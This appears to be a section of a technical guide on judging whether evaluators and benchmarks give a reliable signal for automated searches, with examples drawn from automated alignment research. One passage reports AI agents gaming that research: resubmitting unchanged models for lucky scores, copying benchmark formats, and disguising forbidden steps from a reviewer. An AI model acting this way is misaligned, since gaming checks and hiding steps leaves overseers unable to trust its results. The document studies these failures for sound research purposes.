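### Admission rules and what they can detect

The researchers paired a behaviour with a model only if every benchmark met three conditions:

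| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The untrained model scores below 0.9 | A higher score leaves little room to improve |
| The untrained model scores above 0.05 | A score near zero may mean that the model lacks a skill, which these methods couldn't supply |
| The benchmark has at least 25 scorable samples | With fewer, noise could hide a real gain |

Samples were counted by scenario. If a benchmark repeats each of 25 scenarios with 20 different names, it has 500 rows but only 25 samples, because a model that fails one version will probably fail the others.

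They also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others in the set, and that the model was showing the unwanted behaviour and hadn't just misunderstood the question. Reading 25 examples will usually reveal a common fault but not a rare one. The chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is 93% if 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, but 22% if 1% are.

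Twenty-five samples is a low minimum. For a pass-or-fail benchmark, the standard error near 50% is 10 points. If the same 25 items test the model before and after training, at least six have to change from fail to pass, with none changing the other way, for the gain to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six items is a gain of 24 points. The benchmarks averaged around 200 examples, enough to detect a gain of about 9 points if 20% of the items change.

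*TLA-Prover* (2026), a paper on training a model to write formal specifications of software, describes an early test with only six problems. Solving one more or one fewer changed the pass rate by 16.7 percentage points, and the standard error was about 20 points. The paper recommends using at least 100 problems, which reduces the standard error to 5 points.

The first and third conditions also interact, because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. The table gives the standard error of a score near the baseline as a share of the gap to a perfect score.

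| Untrained score | 25 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% of the gap | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 21% |

A benchmark that barely meets both conditions would therefore be almost useless for guiding a search. The closer the untrained score is to the ceiling, the more samples the benchmark needs.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service the company is winding down, sets looser limits on the starting score. The model must have some success at the task but must not already have the maximum score. The guide also says that experts working independently should agree on the answers, and that a lucky guess shouldn't earn a reward. It suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples before investing in a large dataset.

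### What the agents' scores were worth

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues point out that these figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores, usually about 150.

Despite that caveat, the signal mostly pointed in the right direction. On a held-out benchmark for each behaviour, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. There was also less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison made with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

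Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When the researchers gave the agents only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two benchmarks left out of the score, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. It closed 69.4% of the gap on the usual held-out benchmark, so checking only that one would not have revealed the problem.

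Another model reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and the researchers excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its behaviour. Averaging all the scores of an unchanged model would remove the incentive to resubmit it.

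Reading the records without such a procedure may be misleading. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions.

The test for side effects was the weakest part of the protocol. It checked general ability using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

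With 200 items and scores near 50%, each interval extends about 7 points either side, so two scores must differ by about 14 points before their intervals separate. With 300 items, they must differ by about 11. Intervals are narrower for higher scores, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop the test would detect is roughly 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would have detected a drop of about 10 points on 200 items. Comparing the models item by item would have detected a drop of about 6 points if their results differed on 20% of the items.

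IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every case passed the test. If training had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of ten falls would be at most about 1 in 32, even allowing for the ten cases sharing five untrained models. Anthropic's summary said that the methods didn't degrade capabilities, which is more than this test can support. Chen and colleagues more carefully say that the test rules out a collapse.

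A search tends to push candidates up to the limit of such a test. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best version that passed scored 21.6 and had no margin left on refusals. A version that scored 48.0 refused too often, as did every version that scored between the two. A test for side effects therefore needs enough samples to detect the smallest loss the designer would mind.

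### A worked check

Suppose a new evaluator scores spelling programs from 0 to 1. A program that returns its input unchanged scores 0.31, the starting program scores 0.42, and an expert's program scores 0.78. These scores rank the programs correctly, and the starting program's score could improve by at least 0.36.

The designer then has the search's own mutation step produce 20 variants of the starting program. Their scores average 0.41, slightly below the start, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Scoring the same program repeatedly gives a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability is therefore

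1 − 0.02² / 0.045² = 0.80

If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Only the reliable part of that lead is real, so

expected real gain = 1.87 × 0.045 × 0.80 = 0.067

Now suppose the evaluator is noisier and repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.042, while the 20 variants have the same observed spread.

| | Quiet evaluator | Noisy evaluator |
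|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Repeat standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Apparent lead of the best variant | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Expected real gain over the average variant | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| Expected real gain over the starting program | 0.057 | 0.001 |

A designer who scored each variant once would see no difference between the two evaluators. But the search could reach the expert's score in six or seven rounds if it kept gaining 0.057 per round, while at 0.001 per round it would need hundreds.

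This is why no single reliability threshold works for every search. A signal is adequate if the expected real gain per round, multiplied by the number of rounds the designer can run, is well above the smallest improvement worth having. The margin is needed because gains usually shrink as the search goes on.

Twenty variants give only a rough estimate of reliability. Even if the repeat deviation is known exactly, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.91 for the quiet evaluator and from 0 to 0.59 for the noisy one. The quiet evaluator's result is good enough to act on. The noisy evaluator may have anything from no signal to a fairly good one, so the designer should score more variants before giving up on it.

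Scoring each variant seven times would take 140 evaluations per round and would raise the noisy evaluator's reliability to 0.51 and the expected gain over the starting program to about 0.012. Even with unlimited repeats, the gain would be only about 0.02, because the real differences between the variants are small. To gain more per round, the designer would have to make larger edits or start from a different program.

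So far, the designer knows only that the score will rise. To check whether quality will rise too, they measure the quality of all 20 variants on a held-out test. Suppose those results have a standard deviation of 0.05. For the quiet evaluator, the expected gain in quality from picking the top scorer is 1.87 × 0.05 × the correlation between score and quality.

| Correlation | 95% interval | Expected gain in quality | Verdict |
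|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.21 to 0.82 | +0.056 | Proceed |
| 0.1 | −0.36 to 0.52 | +0.009 | Measure more variants |
| −0.6 | −0.82 to −0.21 | −0.056 | Redesign the evaluator |

The reliability is 0.80 in every row, so in the last one the search would reliably make the program worse.

A low correlation is harder to interpret when the evaluator is noisy, because noise weakens correlations. With a reliability of 0.13, even a score that would correlate perfectly with quality if there were no noise would have a correlation of only about 0.36, and 20 variants are usually too few to distinguish that from zero. The designer should reduce the noise before concluding that the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

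### From symptom to action

The rows of this table are in order, and the designer should act on the first one that fits.

| Symptom | Action |
|---|---|
| The reference scores zero, or a null candidate beats a better real one | Redesign the evaluator, after checking the test setup |
| Every variant scores zero, but the reference scores well | Change the starting point, or give partial credit |
| Every variant scores near the maximum | Redesign the evaluator with harder items, or stop if the quality is already sufficient |
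| Differences between variants are mostly noise | Add samples |
| Differences are reliable, but quality doesn't rise with the score | Redesign the evaluator |
| Quality rises with the score, but the gain the budget allows is too small | Change the starting point, or stop |
| A null search improves quality just as much | Stop, and use the simpler method |
| None of the above | Proceed |

*TLA-Prover* is an example of changing the starting point. Its model wrote four specifications per prompt, but all four hit the length limit and got the same minimum reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. *TLA-Prover* then gave the model a broken specification to repair, and some repairs earned higher rewards than others.

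The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes using a language model to judge whether a phone-operating agent had completed each task. The same attempt could pass on one reading and fail on the next, so the developers replaced the overall judgement with a list of specific conditions and had the model assess every attempt five times. After training with the new procedure, the agent's success rate was 77.42%, compared with 72.52% before the change. The report attributes the gain to measuring the same objective more accurately. But under the old rules an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions, while the new rules require all of them, so the improvement may owe as much to fewer false passes as to less noise.

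*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) builds a similar table into its search. A language model designs what a simulated agent can observe and what earns it a reward, and the model's instructions depend on how often agents trained with the previous design succeeded. The model is told to redesign the observations or the reward at 0%, to make targeted improvements from 60% to 90%, and to simplify above 90%. The success rate alone can't distinguish a useless reward from one that leads to success too rarely to be seen in a few attempts, so the 0% rule may discard some good rewards.

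### What a wrong decision costs

Checking a signal can cost a large share of what one search costs. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the graphics processors. They paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, reading 50 items from each of five benchmarks, at a minute per item, would take about four hours and cost around $600. However, the same benchmarks can serve many searches.

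A check can also reject a usable evaluator. Suppose a search costs $18,000, about as much as the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, and a check costs $500. Suppose also that 30% of evaluators are unusable, and that the check rejects 80% of those and 10% of the usable ones. On average, the check saves 0.3 × 0.8 × $18,000 = $4,320 in failed searches, but in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of cases it prevents a search that would have worked.

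If a successful search is worth $50,000, or $32,000 after its cost, those lost searches cost $2,240 on average and the check is worthwhile. If success is worth $100,000, they cost $5,740, and the designer would do better to skip the check. Testing again after a rejection, instead of abandoning the search immediately, matters more when the result is more valuable.

Sparse signals are the easiest to reject wrongly. A rule that requires one success in 64 attempts would discard about half of the tasks that a model solves 1% of the time. A better test starts from the lowest pass rate the search could use and makes enough attempts to rule that rate out, about 300 for a pass rate of 1%.

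Short pilots can mislead in the same way. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, five searches on the hardest task differed only in their random seed. Two found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three never got above 10%. If 60% of searches fail like this, a designer who relied on a single pilot would reject a workable evaluator 60% of the time. With three pilots, all three would fail 22% of the time.

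### When to repeat the check

The signal can weaken as a search succeeds. Suppose the spelling search in the worked check, with its quiet evaluator, has reached a score of 0.70. Good edits are now rarer, and the standard deviation of the variants' scores has fallen from 0.045 to 0.025, while the noise is still 0.02. The reliability is then 0.36, and the expected real gain over the average variant is 0.017. If the average edit still lowers the score by 0.01, the search gains 0.007 per round, about an eighth of what it gained at the start.

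With pass-or-fail rewards, fewer groups contain both passes and failures as the model improves. Verma warns that the reward curve then flattens, and that a designer may conclude the model has learned all it can when it has actually run out of tasks to learn from.

The link between score and quality can also weaken. For two of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the ranking. Lower ratings are better.

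| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that the audit could detect, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the returns may be diminishing steadily but have not reached zero. Four methods per behaviour are too few to distinguish these explanations. A designer who repeated the held-out measurement during the search could at least see the flattening and decide whether further gains in score were worth pursuing.

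The best reward-hacking method closed 96% of its gap, so its average score must have been at least 0.96. The trained model would therefore fail the researchers' admission rule that every benchmark score be below 0.9. Reapplying the admission rules during a search is a simple way to notice saturation.

Any change to the evaluator, the test items, the prompt or the model that proposes candidates also calls for a new check. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a system that revises its reward while a language model trains, and compares how the old and new versions score answers before adopting a revision. It rejected one revision, meant to tailor the scoring criteria to each request, because it narrowed the spread of scores among answers to the same request. A smaller spread isn't always worse, since the revision might have removed noise rather than real differences between answers. Scoring the same answers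 twice under each version would show which it removed. The system also checks the reward's ranking of answers against an independent standard.

Repeating the check takes less work than doing it the first time, because the search has already produced and scored the candidates. Rescoring the latest 20 shows how much of the spread in their scores is noise, and measuring the quality of a few top scorers and a few random picks shows whether higher scores still go with higher quality. The check is also worth repeating after a long stretch without progress. When twelve agents spent seven days improving a 72-billion-parameter model, they produced the best version 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later versions beat it.
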